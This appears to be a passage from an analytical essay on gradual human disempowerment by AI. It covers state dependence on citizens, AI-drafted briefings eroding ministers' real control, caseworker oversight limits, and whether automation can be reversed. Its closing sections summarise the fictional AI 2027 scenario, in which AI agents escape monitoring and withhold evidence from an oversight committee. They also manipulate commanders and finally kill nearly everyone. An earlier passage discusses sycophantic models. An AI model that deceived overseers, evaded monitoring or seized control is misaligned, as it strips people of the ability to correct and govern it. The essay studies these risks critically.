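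Norway is the usual example of success. It had been a stable democracy with honest, capable officials for decades before it found oil, and its public investment fund is now worth more than $300,000 per inhabitant. A commenter on the online version of *The Intelligence Curse* fairly objected that Norway differs from a country like Congo in too many ways for the comparison to prove that institutions made the difference. But the studies of many countries also suggest that institutions matter.

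A better reason for caution about Norway is that its government still needs its people. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue, and most of the rest comes from people and ordinary businesses. The state also needs Norwegians to teach, police and defend the country. Neither Norway nor any other democracy has tested whether good institutions survive when a government needs its people for almost nothing.

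Local governments offer some hints about what might happen short of collapse. Ross reports studies from the United States, Brazil and Argentina in which windfalls or generous transfers from the central government helped elected local officials stay in office longer. In Brazil, larger transfers also brought less educated candidates for mayor and more corruption. Elections continued in these places, but voters found it harder to remove officials, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment.

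A rich democracy could therefore probably come to need its citizens somewhat less without losing its elections or courts. The oil evidence doesn't show how much less, and it is least useful for judging a state that has also automated its police and army.

### Taxing the machines

One response is to tax AI so that the state can afford to support people who lose their jobs. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and produces, which companies already use to bill customers. At a 10% rate, a $1 service would raise 10 cents. The cloud company running the model would check the token count, use a standard rate if that failed, and inspect the system itself as a last resort.

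They have two main reasons. First, governments usually tax wages more heavily than capital, and AI counts as capital, so a company can save tax by replacing an employee with software. Second, large technology companies are good at avoiding tax by moving profits to low-tax countries, and a charge collected wherever the customer is would be harder to avoid this way. Such a charge would also bring some revenue to a country with no AI industry of its own.

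The proposal has a serious gap on the first point. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, and they say that a chatbot sold by one business to another would not be taxed. A law firm that replaced its junior staff with AI would still get the tax advantage they object to. They exempt these sales to avoid discouraging investment, but the exemption leaves much of the work that AI is most likely to take over outside the tax.

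Even a well-designed token tax would address only the shortage of money. Irwin and colleagues present it partly as a remedy for gradual disempowerment, but a government funded by token taxes would need its citizens no more than an oil state does. Whether people received support would still depend on voters' power to insist on it.

### Votes and shares

One objection is that people would keep the vote, and many would own part of the new wealth. In the example above, a majority of voters would gain from taxing capital at 54%, and they could vote for it whether or not they were useful to anyone. Democracies also support many people whose work they do not need, including pensioners and the man with the back injury.

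A defender of the dependence argument could answer that today's workers pay for these benefits because they expect to grow old and know that they could be injured. That explanation would no longer hold if hardly anyone worked. But the defender would also be conceding a good deal, because those workers got the benefits by voting. Anyone who claims that elections merely reflect economic usefulness still has to explain why governments fear losing the votes of pensioners, most of whom no longer work.

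Kulveit and colleagues reply more convincingly that votes and property both depend on rules a state could change. A legislature can postpone an election, narrow the right to vote, or tax dividends until shares are worth little. Governments hesitate to do this partly because people might strike, stop paying taxes or win over the police. AI would make breaking the rules less risky for a government, though it would not give it a new reason to break them.

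How much that matters depends on who else would defend them. Large shareholders need the courts to protect property, and small shareholders would benefit too as long as the courts treated both alike. Large shareholders have much less reason to defend everyone's vote, because voters might choose the 54% tax. So property may well be safer than the right to vote, but that would do little for people who own nothing. A public fund like Norway's spreads ownership more evenly, but it belongs to the state, and the legislature decides who gets the income. Shares in each citizen's own name would be harder to take away quietly, because each owner could sue.

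If Tilly was right about how people won such protections in the past, citizens have more power to demand them while the government still needs their taxes and service. Irwin and colleagues similarly want governments to pass tax laws before they lose the incentive to do so.

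## How officials could keep formal authority and lose real control

Voters could still remove ministers even if the government no longer needed its citizens' work, but this would change little if ministers only signed what an AI system put in front of them. That could happen through ordinary uses of AI, without anyone breaking a law or overruling a minister. AI systems could choose what ministers read, set out their options, draft the text, report on the results and check the work.

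### From a briefing to a signature

A minister considering whether to tighten the legal test for disability benefits might have thousands of relevant documents and only an hour, so an AI system selects what goes into her briefing. Many such systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software turns her question and every document into lists of numbers, measures how close they are, and passes only the closest matches to the language model that writes the summary. If she asks how to stop payments to people who don't qualify, reports on overpayment will probably match her wording better than reports on injured workers whom the agency wrongly refused. She then doesn't see the reports on wrongful refusals, even though nobody has hidden them.

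The system then uses that briefing to set out her options. It might propose a stricter medical test, more frequent reassessments, or both. It does not list the option of keeping the present test and hiring more doctors to apply it properly, though she could ask about that if she thought of it.

She chooses the stricter test, and the system drafts the regulation, the official reasons and answers to likely objections. She can approve all this in ten minutes, whereas her lawyers would need weeks to start again. A year later the system reports that spending has fallen and the agency is settling claims faster. Both statements are accurate, but she can't tell from them whether the people who were refused could work. If she orders a review, another AI system may carry it out, perhaps running on the same model and reading the same records. It would catch arithmetic errors but could easily miss whatever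 the first system missed.

An official who signs something is making a decision if she could discover a good reason to refuse and could realistically act on it. The minister can still meet this test when AI selects what she reads and frames her options, as long as civil servants, charities and opposition politicians also tell her about the injured workers. Signatures start to fail the test when AI does the drafting, because refusing is then much harder than agreeing.

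The caseworker in the benefits agency reaches this point sooner. If the system sends her sixty finished decisions a day and a proper check takes 40 minutes, she can check only twelve in an eight-hour day. She decides those twelve cases herself and must approve the other forty-eight unread. If one decision in twenty is wrong, the day's files contain three mistakes, and she approves 2.4 of them on average. A more accurate system would make fewer mistakes but also give her less reason to look for them. If one decision in two hundred were wrong, she would have to check files for nearly seventeen working days, on average, to find a mistake.

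A minister signs fewer papers and has more staff, so she can keep making real decisions for longer. Her position changes most when AI also reports on the results and checks the work. Until then, complaints or poor statistics may alert her to a bad decision. Once the same system both advises her and evaluates the results of its advice, she could be wrong for years without finding out.

### Niu's comparison with Imperial China

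Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that Chinese emperors lost control in much the same way. An emperor had the final say on everything but could not read every report from a huge territory. In Niu's terms, emperors kept *auctoritas*, the right to decide, while the people who handled their documents acquired *potestas*, the practical capacity to govern by processing information.

The closest parallel to AI drafting comes from the Ming dynasty. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of chief minister to hold all executive power himself. The paperwork was too much for one man, so a new Grand Secretariat began attaching to each document a slip with a proposed reply. Only the emperor could approve a reply, in red ink, but to write a different one he had to work through the problem from the beginning. The dynasty's official history records that the emperor approved whatever the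 secretaries proposed.

After the An Lushan rebellion, Tang emperors wanted to send military orders faster than the civil service could, so they gave the job to eunuchs at court. These messengers gradually gained control over what the emperor read and when, because they could move some reports forward and delay others. By holding back news of a famine until the emperor had approved a campaign, they could keep it from affecting his decision without forging anything.

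In Niu's third case, Zhao Gao, chancellor to the second Qin emperor, brought a deer to court, called it a horse, and had the officials who called it a deer prosecuted. Niu compares this with training in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they like, including agreement with their mistakes. The comparison is loose. Zhao Gao frightened officials into lying to the emperor, whereas chatbots become agreeable because users prefer agreement, so a minister who rewards flattery is partly responsible for being misled.

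AI models do tend to flatter users, but the effect on decisions is less certain. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including whether to support public policies. The model framed its advice to favour whatever the person was already inclined to do. But in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a donation with a chatbot, discuss it with another person, or not discuss it at all, and all three groups gave about the same amount. Participants had rated the chatbot as more trustworthy, more convincing and more sycophantic than the human adviser.

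### Niu's model and the evidence for it

Niu describes the model in words, as a principal–agent problem, in which one party relies on another whose work it cannot fully observe. The principal is the minister, and the agent is whatever selects, ranks and drafts material for her. The "verification gap" opens when she must approve more than she can check. Niu expects it to widen as the agent gains control of which information reaches her, what the default draft contains, and how she measures success. The "legibility threshold" is the point at which a failure becomes visible enough for the public to notice and dispute it.

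Good administration can raise that threshold without preventing any failures. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 claims a year, and 50 of those claimants used to get frustrated enough to go to a journalist or their member of parliament. The agency then installs an AI complaints service that apologises to 45 of the 50 and pays them within a day. Only five people now go public, so the minister hears a tenth as much about the mistakes, even though the agency still makes 1,000 of them a year and 955 people still get nothing.

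Niu looks for signs of this in ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. Written as an equation, the main test is:

visible(i, t) = a(i) + b × online(i, t−1) + c × t + controls + error

Here *visible* is 1 if the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, has any entry for country *i* in year *t*, and 0 otherwise. The term *a(i)* accounts for anything that stays constant about a country, such as its press laws. *Online* is the United Nations' score for a government's online services in the previous year, and *c × t* allows for a steady trend over time. The controls are income, urbanisation and high-technology exports. The main coefficient is *b*, which should be negative if digital administration keeps failures out of public view.

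| Outcome | Predictor, one year earlier | Estimate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI incident recorded | Online services score | −1.004 (0.498) |
| Incidents per million people (logged) | Online services score | −0.018 (0.124) |
| AI specialists' share of the workforce (logged) | Education and skills score | 0.492 (0.261) |

The online services score runs from 0 to 1, and in the first estimate a rise of 0.1 goes with a chance of a recorded incident about 10 percentage points lower. That estimate narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level. A second method reaches it, but can use only the six countries that had incidents in some years and none in others. Online services show no clear link with the rate of incidents, which Niu takes as a sign that digital government affects whether failures surface, not how many there are once they do.

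This is weak evidence for the theory, and Niu presents it only as a test of plausibility. Niu acknowledges that the same numbers would appear if well-run digital governments simply had fewer failures. A more basic problem is that the database covers AI failures of every kind, including those of private companies. The United Nations score measures online services, which need not involve AI, so a country could score well for services such as a tax website even if no minister reads AI briefings.

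Niu also points to two scandals in highly digitised states, the Dutch childcare benefits affair and Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which automated systems helped officials pursue thousands of people for money while complaints had no effect. Both support the claim that harm can build up quietly. But both eventually became public, and looking for scandals misses the failures that stayed hidden and the agencies that had no scandal because they worked well. The Chinese cases support the mechanism better because they show people gaining power through document handling alone.

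### Where officials deferred and where they did not

The mechanism depends on officials accepting what they receive. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food benefits. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked unaided, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance so they could set how often the chatbot was right.

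| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The caseworkers sometimes accepted wrong suggestions and sometimes rejected correct ones, evidently because they had trouble telling them apart. On the questions that unaided colleagues found easiest, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. On the hardest questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored 65%, compared with 22% for the control group, but they would have scored 100% if they had agreed with it every time.

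These results could become a reason to delegate decisions to AI. A manager whose chatbot is right 98% of the time, and whose staff are right 76% of the time when using it, will question whether the staff are needed. Officials who resist AI for poor reasons also make it easier to argue for removing them from decisions.

Military cadets deferred to AI less than other young people did. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment in which 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, had ten seconds or less to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets then saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education in nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. Cadets switched to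 a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of the easier rounds, including rounds in which the AI was right, against 9.0% for the comparison group. When the AI was wrong, it misled about 8% of cadets and 18% of the comparison group, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure probably overstates distrust. It is based on about as many rounds as there were easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. Wrongly rejecting a machine's output can still be disastrous. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that their ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian.

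Serving officials may follow AI mainly when it agrees with them. *'Just like I thought'* (2023) tested Dutch police officers with a realistic mock-up of a system that predicts where crime will occur. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations made no difference. They might catch some bad advice this way, but they would also ignore good advice that challenged a prejudice. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a review of earlier research, found that in practice police had followed incorrect advice even when their job was to oversee the algorithm. It also found that American judges often departed from algorithmic advice and usually made worse decisions when they did.

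Deference therefore varies a great deal, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests that it depends on the task, the design of the screen and whether people have to answer for the result. But most of these experiments show people the full question and then offer a recommendation, so they don't test the effect of leaving information out, as the minister's briefing does. A selective summary could still steer an official who thought about every recommendation before accepting it.

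The experiment that comes closest to testing the earlier steps took place in Colorado. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which officials who decide unemployment claims worked on real past cases, some unaided and some with a system that suggested which points to investigate and drafted questions for the worker and the employer. Those who used the system rated it highly, and its questions were better than those in the historical files. But the unaided officials in the trial did just as well and just as quickly. The system may have made different officials' work more alike, which would mean that its suggestions influenced what they asked without improving it.

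### Who answers for a refusal

Suppose the man with the back injury asks who is responsible for refusing him. The caseworker says she followed the system, her manager says a person approved the decision, and the supplier says the agency chose the rules. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) call an arrangement that lets everyone involved disclaim responsibility like this an "ethics sink".

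They describe a bureaucracy as a chain of responsibility running from each official up to elected politicians. Officials accept limits on their discretion, and in return take little blame as long as they follow the rules. The chain holds because people care about promotion, dismissal and prison. These incentives don't work on software, so an agency that treats an AI system as if it were an official adds a link that nobody can hold to account.

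Schmitz and Bryson deny that AI makes this inevitable. They argue that ethics sinks result from decisions about how to design the technology and the institution around it, and set three conditions for avoiding them:

- Human lines of accountability must stay clear and fair.
- People whose work AI supports must be able to verify that it is functioning correctly.
- An agency must not use AI where it would weaken either faithful application of the law or the state's long-term stability.

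Meeting the condition about verification might involve the remedies Niu proposes. The system would record which documents it found, which it left out, and why. The software would not let an official approve a serious decision until she had opened the evidence or written down her reasons. A separate unit would have the power to block a system, and every important recommendation would come with a case against it.

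Design can settle who takes the blame, since a law can always name someone, but giving that person control is harder. Niu uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an official who absorbs the blame for a machine she could not really direct. The caseworker with sixty files would fit that description if the law made her personally liable for all of them. To meet the condition about verification, the agency would have to limit her to about twelve files a day, or have her decide a random sample before seeing the system's answers. Either would use up some of the savings that led the agency to buy the system. Schmitz and Bryson are right that design decides the matter, but a good design is expensive, and an agency short of money may not choose it.

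Their condition about stability also conflicts with one of the main attractions of AI, its consistency. They argue that differences among officials protect the public, because some will question an instruction or report wrongdoing when others would not. Those differences shrink if every office uses the same model. But claimants have good reason to want less variation in ordinary decisions, which Magesh and colleagues call "benefits roulette". The agency could make those decisions more uniform and still protect officials who object to a rule, but it would have to do so deliberately.

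Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, doubt that treating AI as part of the machinery of government is enough. They argue that some systems already act as centres of power alongside people, states and companies, even though they are not persons. They add that legal standards for delegating power, giving reasons and reviewing decisions still assume a human official. That is a reason to update the law, but it doesn't require treating the software as a separate actor. A court can already order an official to change a system, and the official can be punished for refusing. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) expect advanced AI to automate officials' discretion and move agencies towards "system-level" bureaucracy, in which staff design and maintain systems instead of handling cases. The person to hold responsible would then be whoever sets the system's instructions,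 not the caseworker who clicks to approve.

### Would agencies become easier to hold to account?

Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, thinks advanced AI could make government more open to scrutiny. In an essay on bureaucracy after AGI, he argued that agencies would perceive, reason and remember better, and that outsiders could follow their reasoning more easily. This is a serious answer to Niu, because an AI system working for a court or newspaper could go through every complaint in an agency's files and notice that hundreds of people had suffered the same mistake.

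The economist Broughel (2026) replied in August, in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, that this assumes an agency's published reasoning "is the reasoning it actually used". Broughel argues that officials often settle policy outside the public process, which is largely a formality. If their incentives stay the same, Broughel argues, better tools will give them better-looking justifications for the same decisions.

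Broughel's main example is the American system for making regulations, in which an agency must publish a proposal and consider public comments. In a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, almost all of 52 programme offices said that comments had led to at least some substantive changes. Comments were valuable partly because detailed technical ones were expensive, and few people would pay for one unless they had something at stake and something to say. AI makes such comments cheap for everyone. Agencies may then start to ignore them, and people with real knowledge may stop writing them. Even before generative AI, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal to repeal internet rules were fabricated, according to New York's attorney general.

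In a response published with Broughel's article, Caputo accepts that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reform is probably necessary, but he thinks Congress, courts and the public could help create those incentives by using AI to oversee agencies directly.

Caputo's argument is stronger where software actually makes the decision. If an agency says it refused the injured man because he can sit for six hours, an auditor with access to the system can change six hours to two and run the case again. If the answer is still no, the stated reason was not the real one. Nobody can test a human official this cleanly. But the test fails when a minister has already decided and uses AI only to write the reasons, which is the case that worries Broughel.

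A trial could test whether Caputo or Broughel is right about benefits decisions. Randomly chosen offices would give claimants' lawyers and outside auditors full records and AI tools to examine them, while the other offices carried on as before. Independent experts would then re-decide a sample of cases from both groups without seeing the agency's reasons. Fewer wrongful refusals in the first group would support Caputo. If that group's written reasons became more persuasive but wrongful refusals stayed as common, the result would support Broughel. For regulations, where experts cannot simply mark a decision right or wrong, the best evidence would be whether agencies changed or withdrew more rules after outsiders used AI to expose a serious flaw.

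## Whether a government could take decisions back

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, adopts the usual definition of an existential risk as one that threatens human extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's potential to thrive. The slow scenario therefore counts as existential only if people can never regain the influence they lose. A government that automated its benefits office, saw it go wrong and hired caseworkers again would have made an expensive mistake, but not an existential one. Kulveit and colleagues state flatly that the loss of influence would be "global and permanent".

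### Why one institution might not correct another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can influence one another in ways that harm people as well as help them, so the usual checks, such as states regulating markets and public opinion restraining states, may fail. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to sway both governments and public attitudes to smoking. A company whose software ran benefits offices could likewise lobby against a law requiring human caseworkers, and pay for advertisements that made caseworkers look slow and unfair. But tobacco is an awkward example for an argument about permanence, because many governments eventually restricted the industry, and smoking fell. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the industry had no way to replace the doctors, officials and voters who brought this about.

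They also argue that using one institution to correct another can move the problem instead of solving it. Their main example is state support for people who have lost their jobs to AI, which gives the state economic power over them. Someone whose whole income is a state payment takes a bigger risk by joining a protest than someone with a private employer. In culture, a state that polices AI propaganda becomes the judge of what people may say, and giving voters more direct power leaves the state more exposed to any influence AI has had on their opinions. Each remedy therefore has a drawback, but it doesn't follow that every combination of remedies would fail.

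The same incentives affect the economy, culture and the state at once, so people cannot count on one of them working well enough to correct the others. Companies resist regulation to protect their profits, states compete in AI research, and some people want to remove the stigma from close relationships with AI. Laws that limit AI also create an incentive to evade them, which grows with the value of what they forbid. If only some countries accept such limits, the countries with the strongest economies may be those where people have the least influence.

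To establish permanence, this argument needs a loss of influence over one institution to cause at least as large a loss over the other. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, and each point lost over either the economy or the state causes a loss of half a point over the other. They lose 5 points over the state, then another 2.5 over the economy, and so on in shrinking steps, until the losses level off at about 13 points for the economy and 7 for the state. In general, if the first loss is *d* and each institution passes on a fraction *r* of its losses, the totals are *d*/(1 − *r*²) and *rd*/(1 − *r*²) for *r* below 1. Once *r* reaches 1, the losses continue until people have no influence left.

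Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that *r* is above zero, but a runaway loss requires it to be at least 1. They list finding such tipping points as an open research question. If *r* is below 1, people keep some influence and could use it to regain the rest.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes an "accumulative" hypothesis in which many smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. She contrasts this with the "decisive" hypothesis, in which superintelligence causes a sudden catastrophe.

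She breaks the process into steps taken from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A small fault spreads from one system to another, and grows as other systems build on the wrong output or as its effects feed back into the system where it began. Past some threshold, the whole network changes its behaviour abruptly. For example, an error in the tax register might make thousands of disability claimants appear to earn too much. The benefits software stops their payments, they miss their rent, credit-scoring software lowers their scores, and landlords' software rejects their applications.

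Kasirzadeh's scenario is set in 2040 and combines AI manipulation, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and the loss of nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with, and the state becomes too fragile to survive a shock. Kulveit and colleagues instead describe a state that may keep working smoothly while people lose control of it.

The weakest part of the hypothesis is the claim that society could not recover. Her examples of spreading failure include automated trading and electricity grids, but markets reopen after a crash and engineers restore power after a blackout. Her comparison with climate tipping points fits better, though it doesn't show that human institutions have similar points of no return. The hypothesis is more persuasive as a warning about a crisis hitting an agency that can no longer work without its software.

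### What the 2026 critique says is missing

Jedlička, whose critique appeared in August 2026, argues that both accounts skip what people would do between AI taking over a function and people losing influence. He says people act on what they believe is happening, whether or not they are right. If enough depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Beliefs about AI could similarly lead people to organise for or against it. Each country's laws and earlier choices would affect who won, as would people's emotional attachment to AI or resentment of it.

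Each of these steps could either stop delegation or entrench it.

| Step | How it could stop delegation | How it could entrench it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Citizens come to see automated offices as a threat | Officials think automation is inevitable and prepare for nothing else |
| Organised action | People who lose jobs or independence campaign against AI | People whose incomes depend on AI campaign for it |
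| Institutions | Some countries delegate slowly or refuse | Early technical choices become too expensive to reverse |
| Personal relationships | People resist software that restricts them | People who grew up with AI companions prefer to deal with AI |

Jedlička's example of an early choice is the width of railway track. Parliament settled Britain's dispute over it with the Gauge Act of 1846, and such a standard becomes harder to change with every mile of track built to it. The slow scenarios leave out this effect, but including it makes a permanent handover more likely.

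He also proposes that society might react to the prospect of very advanced AI strongly enough to redirect or stop its development before it arrives, which he calls a "social singularity". This seems more likely in the fast scenario, which gives people a dramatic event to fear. People would have much less to organise against if ministers gradually stopped writing their own policy options, although mass job losses would be visible enough.

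People resist and lose in both accounts, so the objection that the accounts leave out resistance is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the change and work together to stop it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and opinion, and that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it.

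Jedlička is right that neither account explains why they would lose early on, while the police and the army are still made up of people. The result depends heavily on whether a movement forms before the state stops needing its workers and soldiers, and none of these writers has shown which would happen first.

His strongest point is that if some countries keep human caseworkers, the knowledge of how to run a benefits office without AI survives, and other countries could relearn it from them. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that countries that hold back eventually lose out to rivals, but whether they do depends on how intense the rivalry is.

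The critique therefore shows that the loss need not be global and permanent, but it doesn't rule that out. Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades or set a society's course permanently, and that escaping earlier technological traps doesn't guarantee escaping this one.

### What an agency would need in order to go back

Suppose the resistance wins, and a new government orders the benefits agency to return its decisions to people. The agency would need caseworkers, rules and records they could read, and a way to pay claimants in the meantime. It could lose all of these without anyone deciding to make the change permanent. The agency might not replace caseworkers who retire. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to write rules that suit machines better than people, so a page of rules about sitting and standing might become a calculation with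 thousands of factors. A software update might remove the screen for entering a decision by hand because nobody has used it for years. The government might also never give the order if the minister's advisers depend on AI.

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and much of the government's purchasing, shows some signs of being on this path. It had lost about 40% of its staff since October 2024, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Weekly Roundup* (2026), and it wants to save a million hours of work, largely through automation. Some accounts describe the goal as a million hours a year, but deputy administrator Michael Lynch measured progress as a running total, with 400,000 hours identified by April, in Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks 'million hours challenge,' scaling agency AI efforts* (2026). He said the aim was to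 move people to more valuable work, "not replace people". FEDmanager's *GSA Reports Massive Jump in AI Use* reports that he later put the total at about 900,000 hours. Only about 400,000 of those came from automation, and the rest came from tasks that employees had suggested streamlining or dropping.

AI did not replace the people who left. A million hours is a year's work for about 500 people, at 2,000 hours each, but GSA's Public Buildings Service alone lost more than 2,500 people. According to GAO's *Federal Real Property* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, the service shrank by 45% between September 2024 and November 2025 and did no workforce planning before the cuts.

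The auditors' report does show how an agency loses the ability to do its work. One department that rents space through GSA waited longer to give up offices it no longer needed, because GSA had fewer people to estimate renovation costs. Another could no longer access details of its leases, such as the terms for giving up space, after GSA moved the information to a new system. About a third of the staff who handled property sales had left, which made it uncertain whether GSA had properly vetted the buildings it was selling.

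GSA began to reverse its staff cuts within a year. It withdrew 392 layoff notices in September 2025. Government Executive's *GSA looks to ‘meaningfully increase’ hiring to replenish its workforce* (2026) reports that the following April it told staff it wanted to hire 400 people for the buildings service within six months. By November its purchasing arm aimed to hire 1,000 people, many at entry level, according to *GSA procurement shop aims to hire 1,000 employees with an entry-level emphasis* (Robles, 2026). But new recruits do not replace the lost experience. One employee told Government Executive that recovering from the "brain drain" would take a decade, and a former colleague said he would never return under the present administration.

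So a government can realize it needs people and start rehiring them fairly quickly. But GSA still had more than 3,000 people in its buildings service who knew the work, while an agency that had automated its decisions years earlier might have almost none.

A government could rebuild its expertise much faster if it kept even a few experienced staff. Suppose a benefits agency needs 1,000 caseworkers, and each experienced caseworker can train two new ones a year, who can train others the following year. Starting with 50, the agency would have 150 after one year, 450 after two and 1,350 after three. Starting with 5, it would need five years. With none, it would have to find retired staff, borrow trainers from another country or let AI do the training. Keeping 50 caseworkers would be an inexpensive safeguard, as long as they went on deciding real cases.

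Losing staff therefore makes a return to human decision-making slow, but not impossible. The loss would be permanent only if people also lost the power to order the government to rebuild its staff, which depends on whether institutions can still correct one another.

### A system that England withdrew in four days

Governments have withdrawn automated decisions when the public objected. In 2020 England cancelled its school exams because of the pandemic, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to set grades for A-levels, the qualifications that decide most university places. Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked them in each subject, and the model adjusted the grades to fit the school's past results. When the results came out on 13 August, nearly 40% of grades were lower than the teachers had proposed. Students protested, and on 17 August the government gave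 every pupil the teacher's grade unless the model's was higher.

This is good evidence that public anger can defeat an automated system, even one that a regulator designed and a minister defended. But the government could act within days only because it already had a teacher's grade for every pupil. Without those grades, it could have scrapped the model but would have had nothing to replace it with.

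A state with no people able to take over from its AI systems would face that problem in every office. Suppose a court ruled that the benefits software had been unlawfully refusing people with back injuries. Switching it off would stop everyone's payments, so the judge might well let it keep running while the agency looked for a solution. The agency could go back to an earlier version, buy a rival company's system, or pay every claimant until it had corrected the fault. Any of these might get the injured claimants their money, and a government that could still insist on them would have kept some control.

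The government would still have AI making the decisions, and would probably need AI to check whether the correction had worked. The English example suggests that voters and courts could get rid of a particular system, as long as ministers still feared them. People would need years of training before they could take the decisions back. In most democracies, a five-year rebuilding programme would have to survive at least one election, while the software it was meant to replace went on doing the same work faster and for less money.

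## How detailed AGI forecasts move government decisions to AI

Kokotajlo and colleagues date nearly every step in *AI 2027*, so a reader can see roughly when people stop making the decisions. The United States government signs its first contract with the leading AI company in late 2026, probably loses its last chance to change course in December 2027, and by 2029 has leaders who only appear to lead. The government has far less time to change course than the five years a benefits agency might need to return to human decision-making.

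### The race ending

The leading American company in the story is the fictional OpenBrain, whose models are called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. In late 2026 the Department of Defense quietly begins hiring OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research, though military procurement slows the work down. In February 2027 the company shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council. Someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain, but the President listens to advisers from the technology industry and only adds security requirements to the contract. By August he sensibly worries that the AIs may be flattering him before betraying him, as people have done throughout his career. OpenBrain assures him that they are fully obedient.

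In October 2027 a whistleblower reveals evidence that Agent-4 is working against its makers. Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House expands the contract to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that China is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 then escapes effective monitoring and designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests instead of people's.

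Agent-5 gains authority mainly by being useful. Its progress fits the five levels of delegation closely.

| Date in the story | What AI does | Level of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Analyses data for the Defense Department | Informs |
| December 2027 | Advises Cabinet-level officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress | Recommends |
| Mid-2028 | Makes high-level proposals, which the authorities almost always accept | Decides, subject to approval |
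| Later in 2028 | Plans the economy of special zones full of new factories | Decides alone |
| 2029 | Runs nearly everything while leaders keep their posts | Decides alone |

In the AI 2027 scenario, almost everyone with access to an AI system called Agent-5 talks to it for hours a day in December 2027. Agent-5 deliberately keeps the Oversight Committee from seeing any evidence that would make it stop the project. A minister who relied on an AI system for her briefings could lose control in the same way, even if the system did not withhold evidence deliberately.

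In the scenario, Agent-5 convinces American commanders in 2028 that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons. They speed up Agent-5's deployment, even though they dislike taking people out of military decisions. China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. In both countries, the AI describing the threat also gains from the delegation that the threat is used to justify.

Meanwhile, life gets better for most people. Tax revenue rises sharply, politicians are generous to those who lose their jobs, and by 2029 everyone who wants a luxurious income has one. Leaders go through what the scenario calls "a charade of doing their job". This period is a clear case of relative disempowerment. It lasts about two years, until the AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030 because people are in its way.

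The President and Congress stay in office, but Agent-5 governs in practice from 2028. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs replace themselves with Consensus-1, a jointly designed successor that serves those two AIs' goals, though both governments believe it will serve their people.

Rivalry with China drives this ending, though not quite as the two-state example would suggest. In November 2027 China's leader, who is losing the race and has seen evidence that AI could turn against people, offers major concessions in return for a pause. Most Americans favour talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why the country should stop when it is winning, and he agrees. American leaders reject a way out of the dilemma at least as much because they hope to win as because they fear losing.

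### The slowdown ending

In the second ending, two committee members change sides because of public pressure and their own fear, and the 6–4 vote goes the other way. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, returns to a weaker design that researchers can understand, and builds a series of models that do what their overseers intend.

OpenBrain loses its lead because of the slowdown. In November 2027 the President responds by closing five rival American projects and selling most of their computing power to OpenBrain, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The enlarged Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets the AI's goals, and its formal orders take priority over those of any one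 leader. Members can read one another's conversations with the AI, so that none of them can use it to plot against the others.

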